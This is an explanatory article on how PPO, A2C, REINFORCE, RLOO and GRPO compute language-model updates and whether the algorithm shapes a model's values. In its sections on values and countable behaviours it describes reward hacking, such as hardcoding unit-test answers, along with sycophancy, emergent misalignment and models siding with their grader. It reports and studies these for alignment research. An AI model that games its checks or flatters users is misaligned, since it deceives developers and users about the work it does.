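# Does the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm change what a fine-tuned language model values?

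## What would it mean for an algorithm to change a model's values?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train the network to predict a huge body of human writing, then usually give it worked examples of following instructions, and then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and a training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more probable. The main algorithms for making these adjustments in language models are proximal policy optimization (PPO), advantage actor-critic (A2C), REINFORCE, a leave-one-out form of REINFORCE (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). They differ in how much memory they use, how noisy they are and how easily training goes wrong. The choice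 of algorithm may also affect the finished model's character, such as how often it cheats on a test or flatters its user. Finding out requires care with the mathematics and with the word "values", which people use for at least three different things.

### The fine-tuning loop

In each round of training, the software draws a prompt from a dataset, such as a request for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the model samples a response. Researchers call the model a *policy* at this stage, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A scorer then gives the response a number. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human judgements, or an automatic checker. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common checker for code that gives 1 if the program passes every unit test and 0 if it fails any. The score is called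 a *proxy reward* because it stands in for what the designers want, and it can be wrong. The algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, and the loop repeats, often for thousands or millions of batches.

Many such nudges can carry the policy a long way from the fluent model that entered training. The usual restraint is a frozen copy of that earlier model, the *reference model*. For each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the program compares the two models' probabilities and charges the policy for the difference:

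$$r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called the *KL penalty*, and β sets its weight. With β at 0.1, a response that training has made ten times more probable loses about 0.23 points, a modest deterrent when a passing program earns one point. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many set-ups for training reasoning models now omit the penalty. Without it, nothing in the objective refers to the original model.

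### One gradient, many estimators

Leaving the penalty aside, the objective is the average proxy reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

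The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move along it. There are too many possible responses to average over them all, so the program averages over a few samples.

Sampling makes the estimate noisy. If all the scores on a prompt lie between 8 and 10, every sampled response gets a big push upward, and the useful information sits in the small differences between pushes. The algorithms therefore subtract a *baseline* $b(x)$, roughly the score that the policy can expect on that prompt. What remains, $r-b$, is the *advantage*: positive for a response that beat expectations, negative for one that fell short. The subtraction leaves the average update exactly where it was, as two lines of algebra show:

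$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]&=b(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\\&=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0\end{aligned}$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The only condition is that the baseline not depend on the response being evaluated.

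Suppose a policy has two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and a single parameter that raises the odds of A. The policy currently produces A one time in five. Positive numbers in the table are pushes towards A.

| Baseline | Push when A comes up | Push when B comes up | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.8 | 0 | +0.16 |
| 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.16 |
| −1 | +1.6 | −0.2 | +0.16 |

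PPO and A2C get their baseline from a *critic*, an additional network that learns to predict reward, while RLOO and GRPO compute theirs from the scores of several responses to the same prompt. According to Lambert, the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they limit the size of updates.

There is therefore a case that the choice of algorithm should not matter. If every algorithm gives an unbiased estimate of the same gradient, they all pursue the same objective and differ only in noise, memory and speed. The model's values would then come from the reward, the data and the starting model. Lambert leans this way in practice, writing that the data have the largest influence on success and that many of the algorithms can be tuned to suit a given task. But this is a practitioner's judgement about performance, and it doesn't settle what happens to traits that nobody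 was scoring.

### How the argument can fail

The algebra is right, but it concerns averages, and it applies to real training only under assumptions that real training often breaks.

An algorithm's estimate of the gradient can be biased. RLOO avoids this by leaving a response's own score out of its baseline. Including the score does little harm because, with four responses per prompt, it shrinks every advantage by a quarter, which makes the step smaller without changing its direction. Clipping is a more serious source of bias. PPO and GRPO use it to limit how much an update can improve the objective by changing a response's probability, and where the limit applies, some of the gradient is lost.

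An algorithm can also work perfectly but maximise something other than average reward, because it follows the gradient of a different objective. GRPO in its usual form, for example, divides each advantage by the spread of scores among the responses to the same prompt, which changes how much each prompt counts towards the total.

The argument is about where training would end if it went on long enough, but developers stop when the budget runs out or the test results look good. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, suggest that many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of cheating that the reward would favour, because the models never happened to try them. If so, an algorithm that lets a model keep producing rare responses for longer could lead to more cheating under the same reward, simply because the model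 has more chances to discover it.

The most interesting case for a question about values is when several policies share the top score. Suppose a checker accepts two different proofs of a theorem. Either proof earns a reward of 1, and so does any mixture of the two, so the average gradient doesn't favor either. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning with automatic checkers tends to change the starting model as little as it can, and so keeps that model's relative probabilities among the answers that earn reward. On this view, the starting model breaks the tie. But the baseline can also affect which proof the policy ends up favoring. With a baseline of 1, neither proof has any advantage and the policy doesn't change. If the baseline is 0, each update makes the sampled proof more likely to be sampled again. The expected change is still zero, but the policy drifts at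 random and may end up producing only one of the proofs.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied a more severe case, in which the policy can get stuck on a plainly worse answer. The bottom row of the table above shows how. With a baseline of −1, sampling the bad response B makes B more probable, and the policy samples B four times in five. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour *committal*, meaning that the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. They ran 100 training runs at each of three step sizes, with the same baseline and a choice between rewards of 1 and 0. The share of runs that settled on the option with reward 0 ranged from 5% to 22%, and was higher with larger steps.

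To rule out noise as the explanation, they also compared two baselines, one lower and one higher, that give updates of identical variance. The policy chose among three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and at the start it picked the best one less than 1% of the time. Some runs with the lower baseline ended on the second-best option, while all fifteen with the higher baseline found the best. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) later proved that a baseline equal to the policy's expected score guarantees that the policy reaches the best option in this kind of problem, and that it does so by making the updates less aggressive. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without that baseline.

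It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. The proofs concern *natural* policy gradient, a variant that divides each step by the probability of the sampled option and so takes very large steps when that option is unlikely. For the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable convergence result, although they see the same committal tendency in their experiments. There are also only three options, far fewer than the number of essays a language model could write. Still, the results refute the general claim that unbiased estimators of the same gradient must lead to the same outcome.

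### Three meanings of "values"

Suppose two algorithms produce different policies from the same reward. Whether the resulting models also have different values depends on what we mean by "values."

A change in a model's values may mean only a change in its behaviour on the training prompts, that is, in what it tends to write in response to requests like those it was trained on. $J$ measures only this behaviour, and the whole argument so far concerns it.

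A change in values may also refer to a change in behaviour on new prompts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. On the training levels, it behaved just like an agent that was seeking the coin, but the two would behave differently if the coin were moved. A more worrying example in language models is *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow bad behaviour produces broad misbehaviour. Researchers at OpenAI describe models that learned to write insecure code, or to cheat in realistic scenarios, and then began to behave badly in unrelated settings.

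In the third sense, probably the one most people have in mind, a model's values are the internal aims that produce its behaviour in both places. These aims are much harder to identify. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model following its developers' intentions and a model following its grader's judgement behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. A follow-up post by Mallen, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that the two can still differ radically once in use. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test cases where the grader's judgement and the developers' intentions differ, or examine the network's internals. Most comparisons of algorithms do neither and measure only behaviour. Inferring aims from that behaviour is a further step, which may or may not be sound.

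### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument against assuming that a model trained towards high reward will want high reward. Turner, an alignment researcher, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He argues that algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE will not generally produce reward optimizers.

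His argument starts from what the update does. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in the can, each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, presumably those for spotting trash, gripping it and steering towards the can. Thoughts about the button played no part, so the press doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no particular reason to seize the button, and some reason not to, since a robot that rewired itself to care about button presses would stop putting trash away.

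Turner argues that although training selects for reward, it need not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy, but they assume a learner that explores far more thoroughly than any real system safely could.

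Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will score higher by choosing actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. He would therefore usually expect gradient descent to favour the reward-seeking policy over time. The two policies earn different scores when the reward is imperfect. For example, if one unit test contains a mistake, a model that aims to pass the tests will score higher than one that aims to write correct code. Christiano thought that training would teach "task completion" instead of "reward" only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition.

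Much of this disagreement depends on how often training exposes the gap between reward and task, and whether the model already has thoughts about reward that training can strengthen when that happens. The second issue seems more worrying for language models than for Turner's robot, because they were trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not yet analysed what starting from a pretrained language model would change.

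Mallen and Shlegeris take a position between the two. In their account, a model could reach the maximum reward by pursuing reward itself, by pursuing a long-term goal that high scores happen to serve, or by relying on a collection of habits that each work in one kind of situation. Which of these develops depends not on reward alone but also on simplicity, the influence of pretraining and the path that training takes. This is the same problem as with the two proofs, but inside the network, and it means the algorithm could matter. Turner also says that the choice of algorithm might affect which values develop, but that reward remains a source of local updates under any algorithm that uses it that way.

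There is little direct evidence on this question. Højmark and colleagues found that successive versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more and more with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Both studies followed a single model through its training, so neither result shows whether the choice of algorithm matters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during training, and notes that the discussion still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

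### Behaviours that researchers can count

Since aims are so hard to observe, researchers mostly count behaviours that would look like bad values in a person.

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. In the Fibonacci example, if the checker tests only the inputs 0, 1 and 10, a program that stores and returns those three answers earns full marks but is useless for every other number. Because hacking raises the score that the algorithm is maximising, a higher rate of hacking under one algorithm may only mean that this algorithm optimises better, or that it got further before training stopped.

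*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user shows a chatbot a budget with an arithmetic error and asks whether it looks right, and the chatbot calls it excellent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that behaved much like this. The newsletter article *Reinforcement Learning 101* reports that the model endorsed wrong answers and opened its replies with flattery. Sycophancy overlaps with reward hacking when the reward model scores agreement more highly. When it doesn't, the sycophancy must have another cause, and the algorithm is one of several candidates.

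*Diversity collapse* is the narrowing of a model's responses to a few forms during training. For example, a parent who asks for twenty bedtime stories might get twenty about a brave little rabbit. Each story may be good, so a scorer that reads them one at a time won't detect the repetition. Methods of solving problems can narrow in the same way. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives conditions under which training makes a correct but specialised strategy less probable because other strategies succeed more widely. Since probabilities must sum to one, a strategy can become less probable as others become more probable, even if it never gives a wrong answer.

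## How do PPO, A2C, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO compute an update?

All five algorithms raise or lower the probability of a response according to its advantage. They differ in how they calculate the advantage and how they keep a single batch of responses from changing the model too much.

A response is a string of tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens, each given the text before it:

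$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$. The program therefore makes a response more probable by making its tokens more probable. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO normally give every token in a response the same advantage, because the score is for the whole response. A2C and PPO estimate a separate advantage for each token, which is meant to reflect whether that token helped.

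### REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the oldest of the five and the simplest. Ronald Williams published it in 1992. The name is an acronym, and Lambert suspects that it came before the words it stands for: REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility. Clumsy as it is, the phrase describes the update exactly:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

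The nonnegative factor is the learning rate $\alpha$, which sets the step size. The offset reinforcement is the advantage, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient term. In language-model training, $R$ is usually the proxy reward with the KL penalty already subtracted.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) describes a very crude baseline, the average of all the rewards seen so far in training. It takes almost no computation, but it is the same for every prompt. Suppose the running average is 5, and the policy usually scores 9 when someone asks for a recipe. A poor recipe that scores 7 still has an advantage of +2, so the update makes it more probable. The update is still correct on average, as it is with any baseline that doesn't depend on the response, but a single update may be in the wrong direction.

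### RLOO

RLOO fixes this by drawing several responses to the same prompt. If there are $G$ of them, with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, each response has the average of the others as its baseline:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

The program then averages the $G$ updates. The poor recipe is now compared with other recipes, so its baseline is about 9 and its advantage is −2. Sampling several responses per prompt requires generating more text than REINFORCE and PPO, which typically sample one, as Wolfe notes in *GRPO++*.

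Leaving the response's own reward in the average only shrinks the advantages. To see by how much, write $\bar R$ for the average of the whole group, so that the rewards sum to $G\bar R$ and the other responses sum to $G\bar R-R_i$. Then

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{G\bar R-R_i}{G-1}=\frac{(G-1)R_i+R_i-G\bar R}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,\big(R_i-\bar R\big)$$

RLOO's advantage is the mean-centred reward times $G/(G-1)$. This factor is 4/3 for groups of four and about 1.016 for groups of 64. It is the same for every response to every prompt, so it has the same effect as a slightly higher learning rate. Bay and Yearick (2026) give a short proof of the same identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* and conclude that centring does not distinguish the group methods.

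### A2C and its critic

The "actor" in advantage actor-critic is the policy. The critic, which supplies the baseline, reads the text so far and predicts how much reward is still to come, a number written $V(s_t)$. Once the scorer has graded a response, the program updates both networks. It trains the critic to shrink the squared error between its predictions and the reward that actually arrived, and it updates the policy with a separate advantage for each token:

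$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=R_{\ge t}-V(s_t)$$

$R_{\ge t}$ is the reward received from position $t$ onwards. For a language model trained with no KL penalty, it equals the final score at every position. The advantages still vary along the response because the critic's predictions of that score vary. If the critic predicts that a proof will succeed and the proof fails, the tokens written when the predicted score was highest get the most negative advantages.

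A2C was originally used to play games, where it updated after every five steps instead of waiting for the final score. It used the critic's prediction in place of the rewards still to come. A language model's response is short enough to finish, so the update can use the real score.

DeepMind used A2C to train two of its early assistants, GopherCite and Sparrow. GopherCite answered questions and supported its answers with quotations from web pages. According to *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), its developers used synchronous A2C, in which parallel copies of the model finish their responses before a joint update. Sparrow was a dialogue agent that could search the web and had a list of rules to follow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes its algorithm as batched synchronous A2C, "or equivalently REINFORCE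 with baseline". Either name fits the same training run, since a critic used in this way only supplies a baseline. Sparrow's developers also tried V-MPO, a more elaborate algorithm, found no significant improvement, and dropped it because it needed more computation.

Both teams added a KL penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer, as it tends to do without one. The GopherCite team put the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and gave it a weight of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (here $\alpha$ is not the learning rate). The A2C term had a weight of $1-\alpha$. They then tried smaller values of $\alpha$, accepting less diversity in exchange for more reward.

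### PPO

PPO keeps the policy and the critic, but it computes advantages from the critic's predictions differently and can use each batch of responses for several updates.

The advantages come from a method called generalised advantage estimation (GAE). It starts from the change in the critic's expectations at each token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that token, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which nearly everyone sets to 1 for language models. If a token makes the critic more optimistic, $\delta_t$ is positive. GAE then adds up the changes from that token onwards, with less weight on the later ones:

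$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later terms get in the sum. Suppose a policy writes a four-line proof, makes a sign error in line 3, and earns a reward of 0. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each line as a single token and omits the KL penalty.

| Line | Critic's prediction before the line | Change $\delta$ | Advantage, λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
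|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.50 | −0.42 | +0.06 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.28 | +0.10 |
| 3 (the error) | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With λ = 1, each advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction, as in A2C, so the two sound opening lines are penalized substantially. With λ = 0, almost all of the penalty falls on the error, but this depends on the critic being right. A critic that undervalued line 1 would push the policy away from a good opening on average, not just by chance. With λ = 1, a critic's mistakes only add noise, because its prediction depends only on the text before the token and is therefore a valid baseline.

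For language models, λ is usually set to 0.95. Ahmadian and colleagues compared the four values in the table by training Llama-based models with seven billion parameters on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The training reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so noise is a smaller problem than for an agent that starts from scratch, and reducing it isn't worth the added bias.

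PPO's other innovation is clipping. Generating responses is slow, so it's tempting to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between the token's probability now and its probability when the response was written:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

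The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is not the reference model. The program replaces it with every new batch, while the reference model stays frozen. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed that training should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

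where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. Take $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 and a token that had a 10% probability when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 12% and is flat after that, so there is no gradient pushing it further. If the advantage is negative, the push stops at 8%. The limit applies only to movement in the rewarded direction. If an update meant for other tokens has knocked a good token down to 7%, the full gradient is still there to bring it back.

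The limit is proportional to a token's probability, so it is tighter in absolute terms for rare tokens. If a token starts a batch with a probability of 0.1%, raising it above 0.12% does not improve the objective further within that batch, however well the response scored.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO scored 0.82 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, and −0.39 with no limit. For language models, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average, and that switching it off made no meaningful difference to learning. This may not hold for every training run, because the number of updates per batch varies a lot. Lambert reports that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, makes 16 updates per batch. The open Tülu 3 models used four at the two smaller sizes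 and one at the largest, to keep training stable.

Lambert's *Lecture 4* estimates that, for a seven-billion-parameter model, the policy, critic, reference model and reward model each take about 14 gigabytes of memory. The total is about 56 gigabytes, before counting anything else that training stores.

### When PPO becomes A2C

*A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) shows that A2C is PPO with particular settings, even though PPO's objective contains a ratio and a clip and A2C's contains neither.

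The argument needs only the first update on a batch. At that moment the policy is still the one that wrote the responses, so every ratio equals 1 and there is nothing to clip. The gradient of the ratio is then

$$\nabla_\theta\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

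which is the direction A2C uses. If PPO makes one update from the whole batch and then collects new data, it never gets past this point. The condition about the whole batch is easy to miss. Many programs cut a batch into smaller pieces and update on each in turn, and then, as Lambert notes, the later pieces already see a changed policy and clipping can start during a single pass.

To get the same trained network as well as the same formula, the remaining settings also have to match:

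- λ is 1, so that each advantage is the reward received minus the critic's prediction.
- PPO's usual normalisation of advantages is off.
- So is the separate clipping that many PPO programs apply to the critic.
- Both collect the same amount of experience before each update (five steps, in A2C's case).
- Both use the same optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes, with the same constant learning rate.

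Huang and colleagues set up a standard PPO program this way and used it to train a network to balance a pole on a moving cart. They trained a second network on the same task with A2C, using the same random seed. After 3,000 steps, the two networks were identical.

This result changes how we should read older comparisons. Schulman and colleagues ran PPO, A2C and a third algorithm, ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, and A2C in one. But PPO and A2C are two groups of settings for one program, so we can't tell from the count of wins whether PPO's advantage came from reusing data, a lower λ or another setting on the list.

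### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which keeps PPO's clipping but removes the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train for language models because it must make a prediction at every token when only the last token receives a score.

For each prompt, the program draws $G$ responses from the current policy and scores them. It subtracts the group average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

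$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets this same advantage. Training then maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

The clipped term comes from PPO. The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. As a side effect, if two wrong answers have the same advantage but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, the update penalizes each token of the longer answer one-tenth as much.

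The last term is the KL penalty. In PPO the program subtracts the penalty from the reward before it computes any advantages. GRPO puts it straight into the objective, so the advantages stay simple. For each token it uses

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

with both probabilities taken at that token. This is zero when the two models agree. It is 0.19 when training has doubled the token's probability, and 0.31 when training has halved it. The plain log-ratio would give +0.69 and −0.69. Both versions average out to the KL divergence over responses from the current policy, but this one is never negative.

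The original GRPO run used 64 responses per question, a β of 0.04, and a single update for each round of sampling, so the ratio was always 1 and the clipping inherited from PPO had no effect. In practice, the run was very close to RLOO, with three differences: it divided by the standard deviation, averaged over each response's tokens, and applied the KL penalty in a different place. Many later runs omit the penalty altogether because, as Wolfe observes, a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from where it began.

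### One group of rewards, three sets of advantages

The effect of dividing by the standard deviation is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a maths problem and one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.25, and the mean-centred advantages are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. Under RLOO the success has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, while each failure has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −0.33. For GRPO the standard deviation is

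$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2+3\times0.25^2}{4}}=0.433$$

and dividing by it gives 1.73 and −0.58.

| Rewards | Response | Mean-centred | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | the success | 0.75 | 1 | 1.73 |
| | each failure | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | each success | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| | each failure | −0.5 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | the success | 7.5 | 10 | 1.73 |
| | each failure | −2.5 | −3.33 | −0.58 |
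| 10, 10, 0, 0 | each success | 5 | 6.67 | 1 |
| | each failure | −5 | −6.67 | −1 |

The RLOO column is 4/3 times the mean-centred column in every row. The multiple for GRPO varies with the number of successes. It is 2.31 when one attempt in four succeeds and 2 when two do. Changing the learning rate can't make GRPO match RLOO or mean-centring, because GRPO changes how much each problem counts relative to the others.

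Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the update only slightly in groups of four, but the effect grows with group size. Bay and Yearick prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO's update for a prompt is the group's standard deviation times a direction, which points from the average wrong response to the average right one. With mean-centring alone, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. A problem that the policy solves once in 64 attempts therefore has about a quarter of the multiplier of one it solves half the time under GRPO, and about a sixteenth under mean-centring alone. This result does not show whether the reweighting changes the policy that training finally reaches.

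Multiplying every reward by ten leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged and makes the others ten times larger. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each step to the recent size of the gradients, would cancel most of that increase, but they would not restore the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. If β stays fixed, the penalty becomes a tenth as strong relative to the reward under RLOO, but its relative strength doesn't change under GRPO. Switching to a reward model with a wider range of scores therefore loosens the policy's tie to the reference model under RLOO but not under GRPO. PPO implementations that normalise advantages over a whole batch also cancel a change of scale, but they divide every prompt's advantages by the same number, so the prompts keep their relative weights.

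The figures above use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four. The default function in PyTorch, the software most researchers use, divides by three instead, and Lambert's sample code for GRPO relies on that default. Dividing by three would give 1.5 and −0.5 for the first group.

When all four attempts get the same reward, GRPO's formula divides zero by zero. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero, as they are under RLOO. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all correct or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with recorded success rates. The policy would learn nothing from those groups. But if a critic predicted a reward of 0.3 and all eight attempts failed, each would have an advantage of −0.3 at the start of the response, and the policy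 would still change.

### The variants

Researchers have since proposed many variants of GRPO, most of which change one or two terms of the formula. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it divides by a fixed constant instead of each response's length. Its advantages therefore equal RLOO's up to the factor $G/(G-1)$. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, averages over all the tokens in a batch so that long responses count for more, and raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more.

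GSPO and CISPO handle the ratio differently from PPO and GRPO. In PPO and GRPO, a token whose ratio has moved past the limit gets no gradient, and Lambert notes that this can stop the model from learning from rare tokens that matter, such as a key step of reasoning. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clips that. CISPO limits the ratio but uses it only as a weight, so every token keeps some gradient. REINFORCE++ has no critic, keeps PPO's clipping, and normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group.

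### Five choices behind each name

Every algorithm in this family is a combination of answers to five questions. The table gives the usual answers for language models.

| Design choice | REINFORCE | RLOO | A2C | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the baseline | running or batch average of rewards | average of the other responses to the prompt | critic | critic | average of all responses to the prompt |
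| Scaling of advantages | none | none | none | often by the standard deviation of the batch | by the standard deviation of the group |
| Clipping | none | none | none | yes, per token | yes, per token |
| Averaging over tokens | sum over the response | sum over the response | average over the batch | varies between programs | average within each response, then across responses |
| Placement of the KL penalty | in the reward, summed over the response | in the reward, summed over the response | varies; in the loss for GopherCite | in the reward, token by token | in the loss, token by token |

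These are conventions, and programs often depart from them. Lambert points out that RLOO's advantage would also work with PPO's clipping, that GRPO's would work without it, and that popular open-source tools differ widely in their details. Two teams may both report using GRPO even though one made 16 updates per batch with no KL penalty and the other made one update per batch with a strong penalty.

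The choices also interact. If a programmer moves GRPO's KL penalty from the loss into the reward, the algorithm is still called GRPO, but the penalty is now divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A fixed β then restrains the policy more on prompts where the rewards are close together than on prompts where they are spread out.

This makes it hard to interpret a comparison between named algorithms. If a model trained with PPO flatters its users less than one trained with GRPO, the cause could be the critic, the scaling, the treatment of long responses or the position of the penalty, and each would suggest a different remedy. Separating these causes requires an experiment that changes one part at a time. Ahmadian and colleagues partly did this. They found that a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate, depending on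 the model and dataset. Because they had also varied λ and removed clipping in separate runs, they could attribute PPO's disadvantage mainly to the bias from a low λ. Clipping made little difference.

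## Given the same reward, do the algorithms aim at the same final policy?

REINFORCE, RLOO, A2C and PPO generally aim at the same final policy. GRPO aims at a different one if training includes a KL penalty, and the difference can be large. We can see why by comparing the algorithms' fixed points. A *fixed point* is a policy that further training with the same algorithm and reward would leave unchanged. For a single prompt, we can find it with a little algebra.

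### The usual target

Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the policy gives to response $y$. With the KL penalty included, the quantity to maximise is

$$F(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Now define a particular policy,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into $F$ cancels the reference model and leaves

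$$F(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

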